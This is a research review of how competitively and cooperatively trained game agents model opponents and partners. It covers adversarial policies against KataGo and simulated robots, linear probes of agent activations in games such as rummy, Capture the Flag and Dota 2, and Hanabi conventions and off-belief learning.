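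Both agents trained against a greedy program that heads for the nearest food but turns away if it estimates that the learner is closer. On the scattered map, the agent with the opponent model won 95% of the game's value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, while the plain agent won 77% and 88%. On the dense map, both scored between 96% and 101%, probably because an agent that loses a race there is only a few steps from the next piece of food.

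These figures come from training in which each update used the rewards from three moves and the network's own estimates for the rest. When updates used the reward from only one move, the plain agent often failed to learn properly, and on the scattered map in thin fog all its runs finished below half of the game's value. The agent with the opponent model never failed in this way.

Petran and Edelkamp then changed the opponent and, separately, "blindfolded" the trained agent by replacing the map of destinations with zeros. The table shows the trained agent's lead over the plain agent, in pieces of food per game, on the scattered map after three-move training.

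| Opponent | Fog | Lead with the map | Lead when blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy program (training opponent) | thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy program (training opponent) | thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Program that picks food at random | thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Program that picks food at random | thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

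The agent had never trained against the program that picks food at random, so its lead in those games suggests that it was responding to where this rival was going and had not just memorized the greedy program's routes. However, the opponent model had already seen the random program in practice games.

The tracker sees the whole grid and races to whichever food is nearest the learner, if it can get there first. The lead against the tracker was too small to distinguish from zero. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the learner doesn't know where an ordinary rival is heading, while the tracker's destination depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. An agent's incentive to model its opponent therefore depends on the opponent's goal, and a more hostile opponent does not always make modeling more valuable.

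The blindfold test is an intervention, and its result suggests that the agent used the predicted destinations to choose its moves. But the network never received a map full of zeros in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. After one-move training, much of the lead remained under the blindfold. Against the greedy program in thin fog, it fell from +1.50 to +0.84, which means that the opponent model had mostly helped the rest of the network to learn.

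The results also call for caution because each condition had only three training runs and the plain agent had no record of past observations. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the average lead over the greedy program shrank from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, although it was still 0.60 in thick fog. So at least part of the benefit came from remembering where things were, which doesn't require inferring what the opponent wants.

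The finding hardest to reconcile with the idea that competition teaches modeling comes from preliminary runs, which Petran and Edelkamp report without figures. When the opponent model and the main network started learning together, the model's early maps were no better than noise. The main network learned to give them almost no weight and rarely started using them again. The agent used the opponent model only if the researchers had trained it in advance on games between simple programs. The game was fully competitive, and knowing the rival's destination was worth around half a piece of food per game to an agent that used it, yet the reward for winning did not get the network to use it. A different training method might have. But a network that must learn to model an opponent and to exploit the model at the same time faces the same difficulty whether or not a designer has given it a separate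 part for modeling, because a half-formed estimate earns no reward.

### Opponents from outside the pool

The opponents so far either tried to play sensibly or played at random. An opponent that looks for play the agent can't handle is a harder test. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to fight and play ball games through self-play. They rewarded a new agent, the adversary, for beating one of these robots, the victim, which no longer learned. The adversary needed less than 3% as much training as the victim.

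In one of the games, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The blocker trained in the original self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant, a typical starting position. They changed nothing else. This masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it lost 78% of games against the normal blocker, compared with 47% before masking. The runner's network evidently used information about its opponent, which helped against the kind of opponent it was used to and hurt against the adversary. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with more information, since it could always ignore it.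 A runner that understood the blocker's goal was to stop it would also recognize that a blocker lying on the floor was not doing so.

The adversary won by finding particular positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions, not merely by being unfamiliar. The runner had also never trained against opponents that moved at random or not at all, yet those opponents won less than 1% of these games. The adversary's success also shows that the runner and the original blocker were not at an equilibrium. The runner therefore had neither the protection of an equilibrium strategy nor the ability to adjust to a new opponent.

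The robots were not especially good at their games, but the same approach also worked against a superhuman Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried it on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that was well above the best humans, even though the adversary itself lost to amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A member of the team, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

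KataGo and the adversary predicted each other's moves differently. KataGo chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and in self-play it predicts its opponent's replies as if they were its own moves. This is accurate as long as the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. Against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary still predicted moves as if it were playing KataGo, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. The bad predictions may account for only part of the difference, because the adversary had also done all its training against KataGo.

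KataGo's losses are weaker evidence about opponent modeling than the masked runner is. Nothing is hidden in Go, and KataGo misjudged a shape on the board that it would have misjudged no matter who put it there. The losses do show that an enormous amount of self-play left KataGo with a gap that a novice can understand, and that it had no way of noticing during a game that this opponent was unlike its usual ones. The language model trained to play hide-and-seek had a similar weakness.

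### Attempts at a defense

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix this by training the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to about 10%. But the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker unless its training included that opponent too. With either kind of training, a new adversary beat the runner again, this time by tripping it.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon lost nearly all its games, but after more training it won 47% against an updated KataGo, using a variation of the same trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined later versions and two further defenses. In the first, they trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to beat it, nine times. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one with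 less than 5% as much training as KataGo won 81% of games against it. That attack mostly failed when KataGo searched more deeply before each move. The second defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was to blame. The new program lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

Tseng and colleagues largely ruled out the network's design and suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An agent that faces only an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way has little incentive to explore, and may settle on a way of judging positions that works only between the two of them. They did not test this directly, but it fits the experiment by Weis and colleagues, in which agents that met only one other learner settled into defection and agents that met a varied pool did not.

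Teammates that train only with each other can be just as brittle. In *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen and a score, one agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses (*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, 2025). The method used to train that partner is designed to rule out plain sabotage, so the agent probably scored low because it could work with only one style of partner.

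## What do competitively trained agents encode about their opponents?

The masked runner played worse against its usual rival because its network had been using the rival's position, which it was given as input. It is harder to tell from an agent's behavior whether training to win also leads it to infer facts about an opponent that it isn't given. Sokota and colleagues trained the belief network in Ataraxos on the true identities of the hidden pieces, so they knew it would contain estimates of them. Most agents aren't trained this way, so researchers train probes on their internal activations to find out what they encode.

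### Thirteen hidden cards

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) did this with an agent that plays Indian Rummy. In the two-player version, each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange all of them into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the unseen top card of the deck or the face-up card on the discard pile, and then discards a card face up. A player who takes the 7 of hearts from the pile reveals that they hold it, and probably that they are collecting cards near it.

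The agent's network first learned to imitate a strong hand-written program from 10,000 games that the program had played against itself. This program tracks what its opponent takes and discards. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning for about 328 million steps against two weaker programs, which focus on reducing the penalty points in their own hands. The finished agent won 53.9% of its games against the strong program, which it had never played during reinforcement learning.

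Mohan then froze the network and recorded the 256 numbers in one of its last layers at every decision in 6,000 games against three of the programs. A linear probe used these numbers to score how likely the opponent was to hold each of the 52 cards. Mohan trained the probe on 80% of the games and tested it on the rest, keeping each game whole because a player's hand changes by at most one card per turn. If decisions from the same game had been in both sets, the probe could have scored well by matching hands from its training data.

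Mohan used two main measures of success. The first, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random card the opponent holds than to a random card the opponent doesn't hold. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The second, top-13 recall, is the share of the opponent's 13 cards that appear among the probe's 13 highest-scoring cards.

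| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall | Cards found, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% | 3.2 |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% | 4.8 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.744 | 47.2% | 6.1 |

Card counting rules out the cards in the agent's own hand and the discards, and treats all the others as equally likely. The probe beat it by 3.4 percentage points on AUC and 9.9 on recall. The AUC gap is smaller, probably because AUC largely rewards ruling cards out, which card counting already does well. Recall depends on picking the right cards from those that remain. Mohan concludes that the network has learned to infer private information from how the opponent plays.

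Some of this advantage may not require any inference. When the opponent takes a card from the discard pile, both players know where the card went, and the agent's input includes a record of these pickups. Yet card counting, as Mohan describes it, gives such a card no more weight than one that nobody has seen. Its recall implies that it was choosing among about 13 / 0.373 ≈ 35 candidates. Suppose that three of these were cards the opponent had openly taken and kept. A predictor that listed those three first and guessed the other ten would find, on average,

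3 + 10 × 10/32 ≈ 6.1 cards,

which is as many as the probe found. Mohan doesn't report how many such cards the opponents usually held, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

A second probe, trained on the network's input instead of its activations, would be a stronger baseline. The input is 527 numbers, including both players' discards and the opponent's pickups. Because the network has no memory, anything its activations encode about earlier turns must come from this input. Even a linear probe on the input could learn that an opponent who took the 7 of hearts is more likely to hold the 6 or the 8. If this probe matched the one on the activations, the network would only have preserved the record of play. If it did worse, the network would have combined that information in a way that made the opponent's hand easier to read.

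*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares probes on a language model's activations with linear predictors trained on the visible features of the game. The predictors did almost as well as the probes at identifying the opponent's strategy, meaning how often the opponent had chosen each action. But they did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, while the probes scored well above chance.

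The rummy agent's encoding could come from imitation instead of competition, because the program it copied chooses its moves partly by tracking the opponent. Mohan trained another agent without the imitation stage, and it reached similar strength after about 7,000 of its 10,000 training updates. Probing that agent would have separated the two explanations, but Mohan doesn't report doing so.

A designer can also encourage a network to keep track of hidden information without training it on the right answers. Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, trained two agents to play Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with low-value cards, many of which start face down. The first agent used MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it. The second also had to predict the winner and the players' ranking, and it won up to 75.3% of its games against the first. Haile's explanation is that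 these predictions led the network to retain more information relevant to the outcome, plausibly including details about hidden cards and opponents. The win rate alone can't confirm this, because the extra training could also have made the agent better at judging its own position.

Skyjo players can't see their own face-down cards, so even an agent that encoded the opponent's face-down cards would not be modeling what the opponent knows.

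### Recognizing a type of player

An agent can see all of its opponent's moves without knowing the strategy behind them. *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (Ostrow, Yang and Seo) studied this in matching pennies, the game the seeker and hider play, by training a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from round to round, against 310 simple programs. The programs were of three types. Some repeated a fixed pattern, some chose at random with odds that depended on recent rounds, and some looked for biases in the network's choices and exploited them. The opponent changed every 150 rounds. The network's only inputs were its own last choice and whether it had won, so it wasn't told which opponent it was playing.

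The network adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds. In one test, the opponent stayed put after escaping and moved after being caught, but followed this rule only with a certain probability. As that probability changed, the network adjusted how often it repeated its own last choice, and its adjustments were optimal within the range it had trained on.

A linear classifier reading the network's hidden state identified the opponent's type with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. The classifier still worked after the network had played other opponents for 450 rounds, so the network represented each type consistently. *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (Ostrow, 2022), a conference abstract on this work, adds that the representation and the adaptive play emerged together during training. That correlation is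 weak evidence that one caused the other, because many things improve as a network trains.

An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers shifted the hidden state from the region for one opponent to the region for another, using only directions that had no direct effect on the network's choice. The network's reward fell to the level of random play, which suggests that its performance depended on the representation. The evidence would be more convincing if the network had switched to the strategy suited to the other opponent, or if the researchers had reported that random shifts of the same size did not lower the reward.

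The classifier may also have relied on information about the network's own situation, such as how often it had been winning. A network that has learned an opponent's fixed pattern can win every round, but it can win at most half against an opponent that exploits every bias. Its recent success could therefore reveal a lot about the type of opponent. Ostrow and colleagues don't report how accurate a classifier would be given only the network's recent choices and wins.

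Against 193 programs absent from its training, the network played about as well as networks trained specifically on those types. For 129 of them, its hidden state was close to one it reached against a program from training, which suggests that it treated most unfamiliar programs like ones it had already played. Another 42 produced hidden states far from any of those. In both cases, the network only had to recognize a pattern of behavior, because most of these programs had no goals and none had beliefs about the network's thinking. *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking* (Stepanik, 2023) makes the stronger claim that the activations of a recurrent network that learned rock-paper-scissors encode levels of reasoning. Economists use these levels to count the steps of "they think that I think" behind a choice.

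### Flags and towers

The best-known decoding results come from team video games. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and played about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps.

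The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave them 200 facts to look for with linear probes. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases reached an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They also probed an untrained network, which helps show how much a probe can extract before training.

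Many of these facts are not about an opponent. "Do I have the flag?" is about the agent itself, and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" is about where it is going. The clearest fact about an opponent was whether one was holding the agent's flag, which a single neuron encoded. But the screen displays the flag's status, and an analysis of what influenced this neuron found that it sometimes responded to that display and at other times to the sight of the opponents. The neuron represents something an opponent is doing, but not something that the opponent knows and the agent has to infer.

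OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, offers better evidence that agents anticipate their opponents' actions. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's buildings, and each player sees only part of the map. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small neural networks to predict future events from the agents' hidden states. The networks often correctly predicted the agents' own plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, such as where a character was heading or which tower it would attack. They were also trained to predict enemy actions, such as whether the enemy would soon destroy one of the agents' buildings.

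Predictions of the team's own attacks were best at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of enemy attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. So the agents seem to have kept gaining information about the enemy long after information about their own plans had leveled off. However, the test games were self-play, so the enemy was another copy of the agent that improved along with it, and its attacks may simply have become easier to predict.

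Raiman and colleagues also used nonlinear probes, which can compute more of the prediction themselves than linear ones can. If several enemies are standing next to a damaged tower, such a probe can predict the attack from their positions alone. The study doesn't include a baseline trained on the agents' observations, which would show whether the hidden states contained anything more. Its results are therefore evidence of action prediction, but not of goal inference.

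### What the rival can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) looked for something closer to a mental state. Its task is based on an experiment with chimpanzees, in which a low-ranking animal got more food when a dominant one couldn't see part of it. In the simulated version, an agent moves around a grid containing one piece of food and a dominant rival. An agent that eats the food gains 1,000 points if the food is outside the rival's field of view and loses 1,000 if it is inside.

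The most successful agent saw the grid from its own position and moved relative to the direction it was facing. It took the food in 93.4% of cases where this was safe and left it in 99.3% of cases where it wasn't. Labash and colleagues then trained a linear probe at every stage of the network, including the raw input, to predict whether the rival could see the food. Accuracy rose from the input to the later layers, so the network was computing some of the relationship between the food and the rival's position and direction. The rummy study did not compare probe accuracy on the raw input with accuracy in later layers.

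The same probes show that an agent can encode a fact without playing well. Labash and colleagues trained four kinds of agents, which differed in whether they saw and moved relative to themselves or to a fixed map. Only one kind learned the task well, but the probe could reliably decode from three of the four whether the rival saw the food. At least two kinds therefore encoded the key fact and still performed poorly, perhaps because they had trouble turning it into the right movements.

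The task is based on an experiment with chimpanzees, but it is barely a competition. The rival doesn't learn or try to get the food. It only determines whether the agent earns a reward or a penalty for eating. What the rival can see depends on its position and the direction it faces, so the agent needs geometry more than an understanding of rivals. The rival also never has a false belief. Labash and colleagues call the skill "level 0" perspective taking because their agents needed thousands of practice games on the same task, whereas the chimpanzees had no training on theirs.

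### Interventions and cooperative controls

These five studies differ in what they compared their probes with, and in whether they tested the effect of changing the activations.

| Study | Fact about the opponent | Baseline for the probe | Intervention on activations | Cooperative control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Whether one holds the flag | Untrained network and self-play agent | None | None |
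| Raiman and colleagues | Which attacks it will make | Earlier versions of the agent | None | None |
| Labash and colleagues | Whether it sees the food | Raw input | None | None |
| Ostrow and colleagues | Which type of program it is | None | Yes, reward fell to chance | None |
| Mohan | Which cards it holds | Card counting | None | None |

Without a cooperative control, these probes can't show that competition leads agents to encode more about others than cooperation does. The Capture the Flag agents also had a neuron for whether their teammate was holding the flag, which is a reason to doubt that it does. Who has a flag affects the score whether the carrier is a teammate or an opponent, and that may be enough for an agent to encode it.

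Jaderberg and colleagues trained some agents on *fetch*, a version of the game in which two teammates collect flags without opponents. These agents scored 44 flags per match, compared with 37 for agents that had trained on the full game and were new to *fetch*. The *fetch*-trained agents could have served as a control. Probing both groups for facts about their teammates would have shown whether adding opponents changed what the agents encoded about other players, but the researchers reported only the scores.

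## What do cooperatively trained agents encode about their partners?

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) probed a team of three agents that had trained without opponents. The agents move around a flat area with three landmarks and try to cover all of them. The reward falls as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows, and also with every collision. The agents can't send messages, so each has to find a landmark that the other two are leaving free.

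An agent's input is 14 numbers, which give its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. It doesn't see which way the others are moving, and its network has no memory, so anything it encodes about where they are going must come from its current input.

The agents trained with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that gives each agent two networks. The policy network chooses actions based on the agent's own observation of 14 numbers. The other network, the critic, estimates how much reward an action will bring. Its input includes the observations and actions of all three agents, which helps it distinguish a bad move by the agent from a bad move by a teammate. The critic is used only during training, so it can influence what the policy network learns about teammates but can't give it information during a test.

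After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. They trained linear probes to predict, at every step, which landmark each of the other agents would cover at the end of the episode. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a probe on the observations did little better. A probe on the policy network's first hidden layer was right 50–70% of the time, and its accuracy rose as the episode went on. The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), gives a range of 55–80%. Accuracy was lower for the second hidden layer, which the researchers plot without giving figures. They suggest that this layer represents more about the agent's own next action and loses some of the information about the others.

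The comparison with the observations is a useful but undemanding test. Finding the landmark closest to an agent requires distances, which a linear probe can't compute from coordinates, and the first hidden layer may do little more than compute them. Matiisen and colleagues suggest the assumption that everyone goes to the closest landmark could explain why the probe beat chance at the very first step, but they don't report how well that rule alone would have predicted the outcome. The network encodes something about where its teammates will end up, but this could be closer to predicting actions than to inferring goals.

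Even on this cautious reading, the agents learned without any competition to encode information about where others were heading, so competition isn't necessary for an agent to do so. It remains to be tested whether competition produces more of this information than cooperation does. The landmark accuracies can't be compared with the results for rummy or Capture the Flag, because the games, networks and decoded facts all differ.

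### Agents with favorite landmarks

The first agents that Matiisen and colleagues trained were unsuitable for probing because each usually went to the same landmark. In one training run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict its destination without reading anything from its teammates' networks. The researchers therefore probed agents trained with their order shuffled before each episode. With shuffling, an agent could no longer rely on the first teammate in its input to always behave the same way.

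To test how much the original agents depended on their habits, the researchers replaced two of the three with "Sheldons", simple programs that each go straight to one fixed landmark. The remaining agent only had to take the landmark that was left. In the training run described above, the original team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With two Sheldons, the third agent succeeded 78% of the time when its favorite landmark was free, but only 5% and 2% of the time when the free landmark was one of the other two. An agent that recognized where the Sheldons were going and acted on it would have done well in all three cases.

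The researchers tried three changes to the training: shuffling the order, having all three agents share one network, and training an ensemble of alternative agents for each position so that each agent met more partners. The table shows how often the team covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | With usual teammates | With two Sheldons |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 31.0% |
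| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One shared network | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Shuffling nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, although its advantage over the original training with Sheldons was barely statistically significant. The ensembles still developed favorite landmarks. Agents with a shared network couldn't divide up the landmarks by habit and often got in each other's way, but the Sheldons always did their part.

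So a fixed division of labor helps a team that stays together but hurts an agent that has to join a new one. Agents with favorite landmarks may also encode less about their teammates, but the probe can't test this because the agents behave so predictably.

### Why a hint needs interpreting

Hanabi gives teammates a much stronger reason to make inferences about each other. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5. The team builds one pile per color in ascending order and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all the cards of one color or rank in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and recovers one with each discard. The game ends after three misplayed cards.

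Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than their literal content. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the example of a player who learns that one of their cards is green. This is grounded information, since it is true no matter who gave the hint or why. But if partners point out a card's color only when the card is playable, the player can also infer that it is safe to play. That inference relies on a convention, so it is reliable only if the partner follows the same one.

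Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of inference into an agent, known as BAD. Each turn has four steps:

1. As in ReBeL's version of poker, the players share a public belief, here the probability of each possible card in each position of every hand.
2. A neural network uses the public belief to pick a plan. The plan names one action for every set of cards that the acting player might be looking at. The players share a source of random numbers, so they all know the plan.
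3. The acting player looks at the teammate's cards and takes the action that the plan names for them.
4. Everyone rules out the hands for which the plan names a different action.

Let *B*(*f*) be the probability that the private cards are *f*. If the plan is *π* and the action taken is *u*, the new probability is proportional to *B*(*f*) where *π*(*f*) = *u*, and zero otherwise. Suppose the newest card in a player's hand has a 30% chance of being playable, and the plan is to hint "red" exactly when it is. Once the partner hints "red", the chance rises to 100%, although the hint literally conveys only which cards are red.

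These plans contain definite actions, whereas the announcements in ReBeL's refereed game contain probabilities. Two-player Hanabi begins with about 6 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, so BAD approximates the update by treating the cards as nearly independent and sampling hands.

BAD averaged 24.17 points with two players. Its agents developed a convention much like the one in the example. When one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played its newest card next in over 80% of cases. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents got roughly 40% of their information about the hidden cards from conventions.

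BAD infers hidden facts from a partner's choices, which is the third rung of the seeker's ladder. But its designers built in the inference method, as Sokota and colleagues did for Ataraxos in Stratego. The players also know each other's plans exactly, so they have nothing to find out about their partner as an individual. BAD shows that such inference is valuable in a cooperative game, but it doesn't show that cooperation teaches it.

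### Learning to read a partner without being told how

Exploration makes it harder for agents to learn this kind of inference by themselves. An agent in training sometimes acts at random to discover what works, and its teammates can't tell a random hint from a deliberate one. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions and acts at random 10% of the time. One of its hints is a signal that it would deliberately give for only one hand in a hundred. Without exploration, the hint would identify that hand with certainty. With exploration, the agent gives the hint with probability 0.9 + 0.1/20 = 0.905 for that hand and 0.1/20 = 0.005 for any other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that hand is then only

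(0.01 × 0.905) / (0.01 × 0.905 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.65.

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduces a simple way around this, called SAD. During training, the game carries out the agent's exploratory action, but teammates also see the action the agent would have taken without exploring. They don't need this extra information after training, because the agents stop exploring and the two actions become the same.

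SAD has no explicit public belief, so its recurrent network has to form whatever estimates it needs from the history of the game. The best SAD agent for two players scored 24.01, compared with 23.92 for BAD, when both get zero for losing all their lives. The extra information made little difference with two players, raising the average over 13 training runs from 23.83 to 23.87. It mattered more with five, where the average rose from 21.18 to 22.06.

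The agents without the extra information may be the most relevant here, because they had neither BAD's update nor SAD's help. Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to play without conventions, and it scores 20.92 with two players. Ordinary recurrent agents trained for a shared reward score almost three points more, which suggests they learned to get more from a partner's actions than their literal content. We can't tell from the scores whether the agents also represent the partner's reasons.

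### When a convention replaces inference

Two agents that always train together can settle on any code that works. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint of "blue" means the partner should play the leftmost card. An agent that has learned this code can play that card whenever it receives the hint, with no more insight into its partner than the seeker that returns to the shed out of habit.

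Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The team earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point. Agents trained together learn a code for the light and score 10, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others. When the researchers paired Alices and Bobs from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10, for an average near zero.

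Off-belief learning prevents this by training each agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a random player had taken them, while assuming that both players will act sensibly from now on. A random player's use of the light reveals nothing about the pet, so Bob would rather take half a point than guess. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5. Every pair of agents trained this way finds that solution, including pairs from different training runs.

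The researchers can then repeat the process with a level 2 agent, which interprets past actions as those of a level 1 agent, which gives hints for good reasons, and so on. Conventions return, but each level derives them from the level below instead of from accidents of training. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. Other-play is an earlier method that scrambles the colors one player sees, so that arbitrary color codes stop working. The human-like bot learned to imitate people from records of online games.

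| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run | Human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents came from earlier work and used a different kind of network, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the fall from 23.97 to 2.52 means that what these agents had learned about interpreting a partner applied almost entirely to the one they had trained with. The level 4 agents do far better, but they assume a certain kind of partner and don't identify individual ones either. They scored only 14.46 with a bot that relies on hints about rank. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains that this bot, which was trained with other-play, will often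 play a card safely after a rank hint without knowing its color.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) points out that a fall in score with a new partner shows that a convention existed but not what it was. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) propose a more direct measure in *The Convention Gap*. For every card played, they calculate the probability of a misplay given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. They then subtract the actual misplay rate from the average of these probabilities. Pairs of human players should have misplayed 31.4% of the cards they played but misplayed only 5.3%, a gap of 26 percentage points. For off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

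A large gap is evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information, but it doesn't show that the receiver worked out why the partner made them. A program with a fixed rule of playing the hinted card reached a gap of 15.5 points when its partner hinted at playable cards. In that team, the hinter could be doing all the reasoning about what would help.

The same data include people playing with three programs. Two chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while the third, called Outer, did not. People took similar literal risks with all three, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and 14.4% and 17.6% with the others. Being able to reason about a partner's intentions helps little when the partner's hints don't express any.

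### Language models and varied partners

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models in five-player games. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint, and the receiver wrote down its own interpretation. Another language model then scored how well the interpretation matched the reason, as a measure of first-order theory of mind, and how well it matched the prediction, as a measure of second-order theory of mind.

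Models with higher first-order scores tended to do better in the game (a correlation of 0.76), as did models with higher second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation, but with only 14 models the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. More capable models may also be better at both playing and explaining. The players in a team seem to have been copies of one model, so they could also agree because they shared the same habits. The researchers used existing models without training them on the game, so these results don't test what cooperative training does. The best average score was 30 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 of 25 cards, far below the specialized agents.

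Varying the partner during training can also make conventions less useful. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), whose title states its conclusion, uses a version of Overcooked in which the best way to play depends on hidden characteristics of the teammate. An agent therefore benefits from learning about its teammate, even though both players have the same goal. This fits the earlier finding by Weis and colleagues that agents learned to adapt when they trained against a varied pool of co-players. Researchers who compare competition with cooperation may therefore credit competition with an effect of variety if the rivals vary and the teammates don't.

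## Do agents act on the information that can be decoded from them?

A probe on the rummy agent's activations identified about six of its opponent's 13 cards, but Mohan did not test whether altering those activations would change the agent's discards. The network may have inferred the cards without using them to choose its discards. It may also not have inferred them, because a probe can pick up a fact that was already plain in the input, or do the inference itself. In hide-and-seek, for example, a seeker's hidden state might hold only a record of where it saw the hider, and a probe trained on thousands of labeled games can learn to predict the hider's route from those sightings.

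### Is the probe doing the inference?

A raw-input baseline, which the rummy study lacked, shows whether a fact could already be decoded from the agent's observations. But a network can beat this baseline with very simple processing. The networks of the agents that covered landmarks may have done so just by computing distances.

The comparison is more informative when the fact itself requires an inference. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu told a language model that its opponent was one of two types. In their example, type one chooses action A 28% of the time and type two 63%. If the opponent has chosen A in 60% of rounds so far, it is probably type two. Swap the two percentages and the same history points to type one. If *f* is the observed frequency and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the stated ones, type one is the closer match when

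(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*f* − (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2) > 0.

A linear predictor gives each input a fixed weight, so it can't compute this product, which is why the predictors trained on the game's visible features failed to identify the opponent's type. The probe on the activations was also linear but succeeded, so the language model must have done most of the comparison.

The more powerful a probe is, the harder it is to tell whether the network computed the decoded information or the probe learned to compute it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorize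 them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
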